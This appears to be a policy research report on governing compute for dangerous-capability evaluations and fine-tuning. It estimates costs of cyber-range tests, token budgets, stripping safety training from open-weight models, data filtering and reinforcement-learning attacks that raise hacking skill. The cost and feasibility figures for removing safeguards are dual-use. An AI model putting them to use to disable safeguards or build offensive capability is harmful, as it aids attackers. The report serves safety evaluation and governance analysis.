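# Governing access to compute for dangerous-capability evaluations and fine-tuning

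## What is being governed, and why through hardware?

Compute governance steers what people do with artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware it runs on. Most of the literature deals with the enormous training runs that produce new models, but smaller uses of the hardware raise a separate problem. Evaluators need chips to test whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and people who want to make a model more dangerous often need the same chips for the same kind of job.

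### Chips, models and units

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 GPU. Operators connect accelerators into clusters, which range from a single server to halls holding tens of thousands of chips. A compute provider is a company or public body that lets others use its accelerators.

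A language model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are word pieces. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, using a huge body of text, so that the model predicts the next token better. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce text, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A single request takes far less compute than a training run, but the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that requests from a very large user base can add up to more compute than the training took. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower material and with a small fraction of the original compute. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives outsiders access through an interface.

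The word "compute" covers both the capacity of the hardware and the amount of calculation someone does with it. The unit for the amount is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. The speed of a chip is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second, and the two differ as the distance a car travels differs from its speed. Clusters grant and bill time in GPU-hours (one accelerator for one hour), while legislators write thresholds in FLOP, so anyone who works with both needs a conversion:

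FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × sustained FLOP per second

"Sustained" matters because no real job keeps a chip at its peak. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or roughly 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. The 40 percent figure is a convention, and it is too high for some jobs. Generating text, for example, often leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle more of the time than training does.

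### Two activities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published one in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model under test started on one machine with a network connection and no login details. Its only instruction was to obtain the password hash of the research domain's administrator. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).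 Among other caveats, the same article notes that the network had no human defenders and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off because it wanted to know what the models could do and could not learn that from a refusal. This is part of what evaluators call elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its full ability, whether through better tools, larger budgets or fine-tuning. The Zero Energy test used only inference and did not change the models' weights.

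Fine-tuning goes further, and the clearest published case comes from OpenAI. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before releasing it in August 2025. The team used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for some outputs over others. One stage rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero while scores on general science questions held up. For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and trained it on specialist datasets. One dataset contained laboratory protocols with errors inserted for the model to find, because it trailed human experts most at debugging protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles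 with a checkable answer.

The resulting models still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to fall short of its "High" danger level. The biology version scored slightly higher than other open-weight models, but the comparison understates what those models can do because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, they did not give them the same fine-tuning. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company is not releasing the fine-tuned versions.

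Other developers now do something similar. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes pre-release tests on "abliterated" copies, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any frontier open-weight release. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models that would itself have to pay for such tests.

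### Which models count

The models at issue are the strongest ones and those just behind them, often called "frontier-adjacent". That term has no settled definition, and "frontier" itself has several. Laws tend to define the frontier by training compute. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, counts three US states that set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, while the European Union presumes systemic risk from 10^25. She objects that developers can derive a smaller model from a strong one and keep much of its ability with a fraction of the compute, so two equally capable models may fall under different rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability rather than a fixed compute threshold, with a boundary that moves as the technology advances.

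Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier also vary too much to give a precise definition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months on its own capability index. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models for tests they can see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap only at under a year. A frontier-adjacent model therefore has to be defined loosely, as one close behind the strongest, including the best open-weight models and modified versions of them.

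Such models can still be harmful despite being some months behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on its page *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates.

### The case for hardware

The standard argument for governing AI through chips comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They contend that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

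- **It is detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, and it sits in a building that needs permits and a grid connection.
- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same chip-hour. A published algorithm or a downloaded model, by contrast, can spread at almost no cost, and nobody can call the copies back.
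- **It is quantifiable.** Regulators can count chips and look up their speed, which is more than they can do with talent.
- **Its supply chain is concentrated.** When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed over 90 percent of data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines on which TSMC depended.

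They use these properties to identify three ways of governing AI through compute. Visibility means knowing who is developing and running powerful AI, for example through reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. Allocation means shifting resources towards some projects and away from others, as governments do when they give academics time on public supercomputers. Enforcement means responding when rules are broken. One of their examples, close to the subject of this report, is that a cloud company could require a developer to submit audit results before granting it the compute for a large deployment.

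Sastry and colleagues say that much of this is exploratory, and they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable. They warn that monitoring could expose private or commercial information and that central control over compute could entrench whoever holds it. They also expect governing through compute to become less effective as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. A given level of danger therefore requires less hardware each year, even if the strongest models keep needing more.

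The argument for governing through hardware works best for a handful of very large training runs, and this is its most important limit when applied to evaluation and fine-tuning. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, and they advise regulators to leave small-scale compute alone. A hardware rule that followed this advice would not cover a job of that size.

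Wallace and colleagues had a different attacker in mind, one with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on GPU time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. At the $5.60 per H100-hour that Sastry and colleagues used in their estimates, a million dollars buys about 180,000 hours, or 250 chips for a month. That is roughly 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about one four-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. A regulator who looks only for frontier training runs would miss it, but a compute provider would probably notice an order that large. If hardware controls can do anything about dangerous fine-tuning, they will probably work at the level of providers and cluster operators, and against attempts to add capability to large models, though they can't stop people from stripping the refusals from small ones.

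### The evaluator's dilemma

Wallace and colleagues had to build a dangerous version of gpt-oss to learn how dangerous the model could become. This is the central difficulty, because a rule that forbade using accelerators to make such a model would, read literally, have forbidden the safety test as well. The training method, data and chip hours could be identical for an evaluator and an attacker. The differences are who the people are and what happens to the weights afterwards, and a chip detects neither. That is one reason proposals in this area rely on know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who its customer is and looks for signs of risk.

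A provider that decides on requests for compute can give evaluators too little. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical cyber evaluations allow, and solve tasks they had never solved before. An evaluator with a small compute grant may therefore report that a model lacks an ability it has. For an open-weight model, this mistake is permanent once the weights are released, because the developer cannot recall them.

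The provider can instead supply compute to someone who misuses it, and even one such grant might enable misuse by others. Tse and colleagues describe how a well-resourced team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users could then download without doing any training themselves.

How to weigh these errors depends on the model. If OpenAI's measurements are right, a leak of the fine-tuned gpt-oss would have added little to what people could already get. Leaks of later models could matter more. Diario TI reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects the kind of ability that GPT-6.2 Astra showed to reach open-weight models during 2027, and a worst-case version of such a model would be much more dangerous to keep on a shared cluster. But the need for testing also grows with the danger, so the danger doesn't justify simply refusing the compute. Unless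 the provider has some other way to tell applicants apart, lowering the compute ceiling for everyone reduces the risk of supplying misusers only by leaving more evaluators without enough compute.

Discussions of "access" tend to blur three tasks that call for different tools. Allocating compute here means granting a project a stated amount for a stated period, which is narrower than Sastry and colleagues' use of the word. It requires judging whose work deserves the compute. Limiting means enforcing a quota, which software can do without assessing the purpose of the work. Auditing means establishing afterwards how much compute a project used and, as far as possible, what for. A cluster can do one of these well and the others poorly. For example, a strict quota on GPU-hours leaves no record of whether a user ran a test or developed a weapon.

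Access to hardware is also separate from access to a model. With a closed model, the developer decides whether to give an outside evaluator a version without safeguards. AISI could not have run its test without OpenAI's cooperation, however many GPUs it rented. With an open-weight model, the developer loses this control once the weights are public, and limiting access to hardware is one of the few controls left. Tse and colleagues think it is still a meaningful control for the largest models, which take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune. Developers can also keep control for longer by delaying the release of the weights. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM 5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights, and during that period it could still decide who tested the model and in what form.

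## How much compute does a dangerous-capability evaluation need?

A test like Zero Energy uses compute to run the model while it works on a task. The model reads the task, tries a command, reads the output and tries something else until it succeeds or uses up its token budget, the limit on how much text it can read and write in one attempt. The evaluator sets this budget, and the score depends on it, so an evaluation has no single compute requirement. An evaluator can measure how the score changes as the budget grows, and whether it was still rising when the attempts stopped.

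### How scores move with the budget

The broadest measurement is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at AISI tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI made five attempts at every task in five benchmarks under each of two conditions. In the feedback condition, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right (or, on one benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The team added earlier AISI data on two cyber benchmarks, both run only in the feedback condition: a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

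The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. A model can't process that much text at once, so the software replaced older parts of the transcript with the model's own summary. In the main experiment, models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, unless they kept giving the same one.

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores on the five main benchmarks at the usual published budget and at their own cap. The last column below puts the gains on a common scale, using a rough calculation from their averages.

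| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget and new cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
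| HealthBench (Hard) | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain of 1.3 points on TerminalBench doesn't show that the curve had flattened, because the budget had grown by only about a third. The team's test for flattening compares the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and counts a curve as flat if the gain is below one point per tenfold increase in the budget. By that test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. So were all ten that attempted the capture-the-flag suite, at 50 million, and three of the five that attempted The Last Ones, at up to 100 million.

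Performance did level off on some other benchmarks. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between the usual budget and the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones mostly kept improving, but the subset has only twelve tasks, so each task is worth about eight percentage points. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

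AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks. That figure differs from the gains in the table because AISI measured from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from published budgets that are already large.

### What cyber tests cost

The finding that recent models can use 10 to 50 times the usual budget comes from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the joint work with Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Overall, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

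success at budget B = success at budget A + k × log₂(B / A)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The token budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, so k is about 5.4 points per doubling. The first 5.4 points require an extra 2 million tokens per attempt and the last 5.4 require an extra 25 million, so an evaluator who wants to get near the top of such a curve uses most of the tokens on the final gains.

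Single runs are still cheap. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million cap and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few.

Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, cost more. The Last Ones, one such range, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network. This seventyfold spread in price suggests that token count alone is a poor guide to how much hardware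 an evaluation will use.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, needed still more compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the earlier GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, as Help Net Security reports. Runs varied widely, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000. AISI spent five months building the range, which probably cost more than the tokens.

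Newer models do need fewer tokens to solve a given task. On capture-the-flag tasks that a model could solve, McFadyen and colleagues' regression implies that the newest models needed about a quarter of the output tokens that the oldest did. Evaluations won't necessarily need less compute, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which evaluators then have to test.

### Cost per success

The price of a run leaves out how many runs it takes to get a result. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts, failures included, divided by the number that succeeded:

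cost per success = average spend per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

When the token cap is very low, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. Raising the cap lowers this cost as long as successes grow faster, in percentage terms, than spending. Eventually the model has solved most of what it is going to solve, and the extra tokens go to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake or are stuck in a dead end, so the cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular both saw this fall and rise on their difficult challenges, and AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget without overspending.

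The cap that minimizes tokens per success is a poor choice for evaluating dangerous capabilities. If every attempt uses its full budget, the model whose success rate rises from 5 to 30 percent uses 40 million tokens per success at a cap of 2 million, 76 million at a cap of 16 million, and 167 million at a cap of 50 million. The minimum is near a cap of 3 million, where the model succeeds about 8 percent of the time. An evaluator who used that cap would report 8 percent for a model that can reach 30. A determined attacker might willingly use four or five times the minimum number of tokens to get into one particular network.

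*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how success rises with spending on Cybench, a public set of 39 hacking challenges. The cheap open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 percent of them with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with a cap of $2.10. The average cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45. The four additional challenges solved under the higher cap cost far more than that average, about $18 in total or roughly $4.60 each, but that is still too little to deter anyone.

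### A worked budget

AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each makes 355 runs. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that costs about $3,550. If every run cost $60, the total would be $21,300, which is effectively the maximum at those prices. Both totals are for one model under one condition.

The compute an evaluation uses depends partly on how well the model does. A successful attempt can stop early, while a failing one tends to run on towards the cap. Showing that a model can't do something therefore usually takes more compute than showing that it can.

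Testing one model under one condition is rarely enough. After AISI published its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A result from an early checkpoint can therefore go out of date even if the developer releases no new model. Evaluators may also want to run each checkpoint with safeguards on and off, or with different tools.

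Suppose an evaluator tests three checkpoints under two conditions, which makes six passes, and adds the two ranges:

| Part of the evaluation | One pass | Six passes |
|---|---|---|
| 355 capture-the-flag runs at $10 | $3,550 | $21,300 |
| The same runs at $60 | $21,300 | $127,800 |
| 10 runs of The Last Ones at $85 | $850 | $5,100 |
| 12 runs of Zero Energy at $168 | $2,016 | $12,096 |
| The same runs at $429 | $5,148 | $30,888 |

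The total is between about $38,000 and $164,000. The prices are for different models and different months, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The total is well below the $1 million of GPU time that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker. Fine-tuning the model to draw out its abilities would cost extra.

The compute an evaluation needs depends on the number of attempts as well as their length. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30 percent is its true success rate, an evaluator who ran only five attempts would have about a one in six chance of seeing no success. If a model succeeds 10 percent of the time, five attempts will probably all fail, and it takes 29 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Running 29 attempts instead of five on every task would take nearly six times as much compute.

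### How a quota turns "cannot" into "ran out of budget"

Suppose the evaluator's compute quota covers the same 355 attempts, but at 2.5 million tokens each instead of 50 million. The score counts the attempts that succeed within this cap. A higher cap can add successes but can't remove any, so any error from a low cap makes the model look safer than it is. Running more attempts would reduce random noise but not this error, because even ten thousand attempts would only measure more precisely what the model can do with 2.5 million tokens.

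The error is also largest for the tasks that worry evaluators most. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute and millions for tasks that take an hour, and work that would take a week runs into billions. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, but a fixed token cap will tend to cut off the longest tasks first, and a real intrusion is a long task. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the current frontier, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

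GPT-5.5 is the clearest single example of a token budget making a model look less capable than it is. AISI estimates that six tasks in its suite would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt and fell short on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

AISI keeps the low cap for its trend line because it wants to compare models over time, and without the cap success rates are too high to calculate a task length. That is a reasonable use of a small budget, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the model's limit. But the cap also affects the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

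Budgets that were generous in March 2026 were too small by December. A cap of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. Time limits can also stop runs that would have succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that went to completion. Those runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so most would have failed on a cluster that ended every job after a day.

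An evaluator with a fixed compute grant might split it into many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on their five main benchmarks by dividing one total budget among ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts beat a single long one once the total passed about 219,000 tokens. On the three benchmarks where the model works in a persistent environment, including TerminalBench, the total had to reach several million tokens before splitting helped, because each attempt needs more tokens to make progress. Hacking a network also involves working in a persistent environment, so a small grant is probably better used on a few long attempts, although the team did not run this comparison on cyber tasks.

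The reason an attempt ended helps somewhat in telling whether it failed for lack of tokens or because of the model's limits. On TerminalBench with feedback, about 39 percent of the failed attempts had exhausted their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 1 percent had, and in the rest the model had started repeating the same answer. A larger budget might have changed the TerminalBench results, whereas the SWE-Bench Pro failures look more like a limit of the model, at least with those tools. Readers seldom get this information. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used, and 42 did not state a token budget.

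Disagreements between evaluators are hard to interpret for the same reason. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but in AISI's tests the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The findings may be compatible, because the targets were different and the router error in Zero Energy gave the model a better start than AISI had intended. Reconciling them would require knowing the budget for each evaluation as well as its targets.

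AISI is trying to forecast results at high token budgets from runs at lower ones, which would reduce the compute evaluations need, but it still lists whether this is possible as an open question. The logarithmic rule describes averages over many tasks, so it gives little help with a single long task, where a model may complete nothing at 10 million tokens and the whole attack at 50 million.

### Where extra budget buys little

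Some failures have nothing to do with the token budget. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts. Weak models can also reach the limit of their ability. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well within the tested range, apparently because it couldn't get past the next steps.

The benefit of more compute also depends on the type of task. Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 Flash defensive tasks, in which an agent searches security logs to work out what an intruder did. Doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised the score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, while the model made nearly 500 more tool calls. The stronger models did well with fewer searches. Even on the offensive challenges, GPT-5.5 found most of its solutions below the lower cap. AISI notes that METR's results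 suggest the gains from high budgets may not hold for all software tasks.

AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. If that is right, extra compute could help much less in biology than in hacking, because a model can't test a proposed change to a laboratory protocol without a laboratory.

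None of these studies measured help with biological weapons. Scores on the nearest benchmark, HealthBench, improved the least with larger token budgets, but this is weak evidence for giving biological evaluations small budgets. HealthBench tests clinical conversations without tools, and its results did improve when the tokens were spent differently. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget into ten independent attempts, the share of cases with at least one passing answer rose from 50 to 78 percent. Someone would still have to recognise the good answer among the ten. In a hacking challenge, the captured flag shows immediately which attempt succeeded, but judging a biological protocol may take an expert, and an evaluation can run short of expert time well before it runs short of compute.

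## How much compute does dangerous fine-tuning need?

The compute needed depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals so that it will use abilities it already has has cost researchers a few hundred dollars or less. Teaching a small model about a field it knows little about, such as virology, can be just as cheap. Making a model better at carrying out tasks, usually through reinforcement learning, can cost millions of dollars.

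For training on a fixed body of text, a standard approximation gives the amount of calculation:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model processes the text, and about four more when the software works out how to change the weights. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The total of about six operations per parameter per token is too low for reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate the text it learns from.

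### Removing refusals

The $200 figure for removing Llama 2 Chat's safety training dates from 2023. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, trace it to work on the 70-billion-parameter version. They also cite a team that removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version, and another that needed only about a hundred training examples.

Assuming those examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass over them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than a minute on one H100. A compute threshold low enough to cover this run would also cover almost everything else people do with a GPU.

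*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many people who want such a model can therefore download one without using any training compute. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a cluster operator who finds that a model no longer refuses harmful requests can't infer that the user intended this.

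Fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's protections. Toh and Jain cite a team that did this through the developer's own fine-tuning service, although the developer can detect such an attempt and cut off the customer.

How much an attacker gains from fine-tuning depends on what the model could already do. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's biology fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. On OpenAI's hacking tests, the released gpt-oss never refused, so removing refusals gave an attacker nothing.

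### Adding knowledge of a field

A developer can try to make dangerous fine-tuning harder by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered out text related to biological threats. The stricter filter checked each document against a list of key terms and discarded about 8 percent of the main training documents.

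The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens. Other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Ten thousand steps sounds like a heavy attack, but the formula gives a small number:

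6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is roughly 9 H100-hours, or $50 at the $5.60 an hour used earlier. The filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, but the developer has to do it only once.

An attacker with a million dollars could afford about 20,000 runs of that size, so the experiment tested only the bottom of the range of budgets that matter. But spending the whole budget on fresh text would take about 6 trillion tokens, and probably nobody has that much specialist writing on biological threats. For this kind of fine-tuning, restricting data may therefore be more effective than restricting chips. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from a collection of 24,453 biology papers and other documents that researchers must apply to access.

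The result has limits. The team used proxy questions for harmful knowledge, mainly in a four-way multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 percent. The team trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50 percent, so the filters had only modest knowledge to suppress. More seriously, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Someone who already has the documents may not need to train the knowledge into the model.

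OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that cut. The remaining material may have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering matter, but say developers disclose too little about their filters for precise comparisons. In their reading of the evidence, filtering works best on whole fields of science and poorly on simple tendencies such as refusing. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

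They also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make the attack expensive. In the experiment, the safeguard on a small model resisted fine-tuning that used up to about $50 worth of accelerator time.

### Raising skill with reinforcement learning

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, is the best public evidence on expensive fine-tuning attacks. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which is not a measure of what OpenAI's experiments cost. They also assumed the attacker had strong reinforcement-learning software and could collect specialist data, advantages many real attackers would lack.

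In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and trailed it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four external tests from SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and to removing refusals, which is the cheapest kind of fine-tuning. Much of what their imagined attacker gained with a million-dollar budget therefore didn't require more expensive training.

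In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges raised its scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Training on a stronger model's successful solutions, or having gpt-oss choose among several next moves, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many tries might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

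These results are a poor guide to the risk in December 2026, though they were reassuring in 2025. Most of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. AISI's range results show that models have since improved in these areas. Training that didn't help a model unable to finish a long task might be much more effective on a model that can finish one. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

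Suppose a team trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 264 challenges for ten rounds, with 16 attempts at each challenge per round and 50,000 tokens per attempt. The model would generate about 2.1 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the total is 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1,200 H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. If utilisation were only 10 percent because generation uses the chips inefficiently, the job would take about 4,700 H100-hours and cost $27,000.

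The compute needed depends most on the length of the attempts. At 5 million tokens per attempt, still far below what Zero Energy required, the same training would take about 470,000 H100-hours and cost $2.7 million. Training a model to carry out long attacks is therefore much more visible to a compute provider than removing its refusals. This kind of fine-tuning is also the least likely to run short of text, because the model generates its own.

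### The EU's one-third criterion

The European Union has the most developed legal rule on fine-tuning compute. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

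If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute went into training the original model, and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and takes on the duties that apply to such models, including evaluating them and reducing their risks.

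The formula shows what the criterion means in practice. If the original training and the fine-tuning both use all the parameters, the parameters cancel out:

fine-tuning compute / original compute = fine-tuning tokens / original tokens

To cross the threshold, the modifier therefore has to train on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, that would be about 183 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 300 million, about one six-hundredth of that. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be above 3 trillion.

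The table compares the quantities at 40 percent utilisation and $5.60 per H100-hour. The attacks on larger models are hypothetical, with training assumed to use every parameter.

| Job or threshold | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million tokens, 6.9 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^19 | 9 | $50 |
| Same tokens, 100 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10^20 | 130 | $700 |
| Same tokens, 1 trillion parameters | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1,300 | $7,000 |
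| One third of the original compute, 6.9-billion-parameter models | 7.6 × 10^21 | 5,300 | $30,000 |
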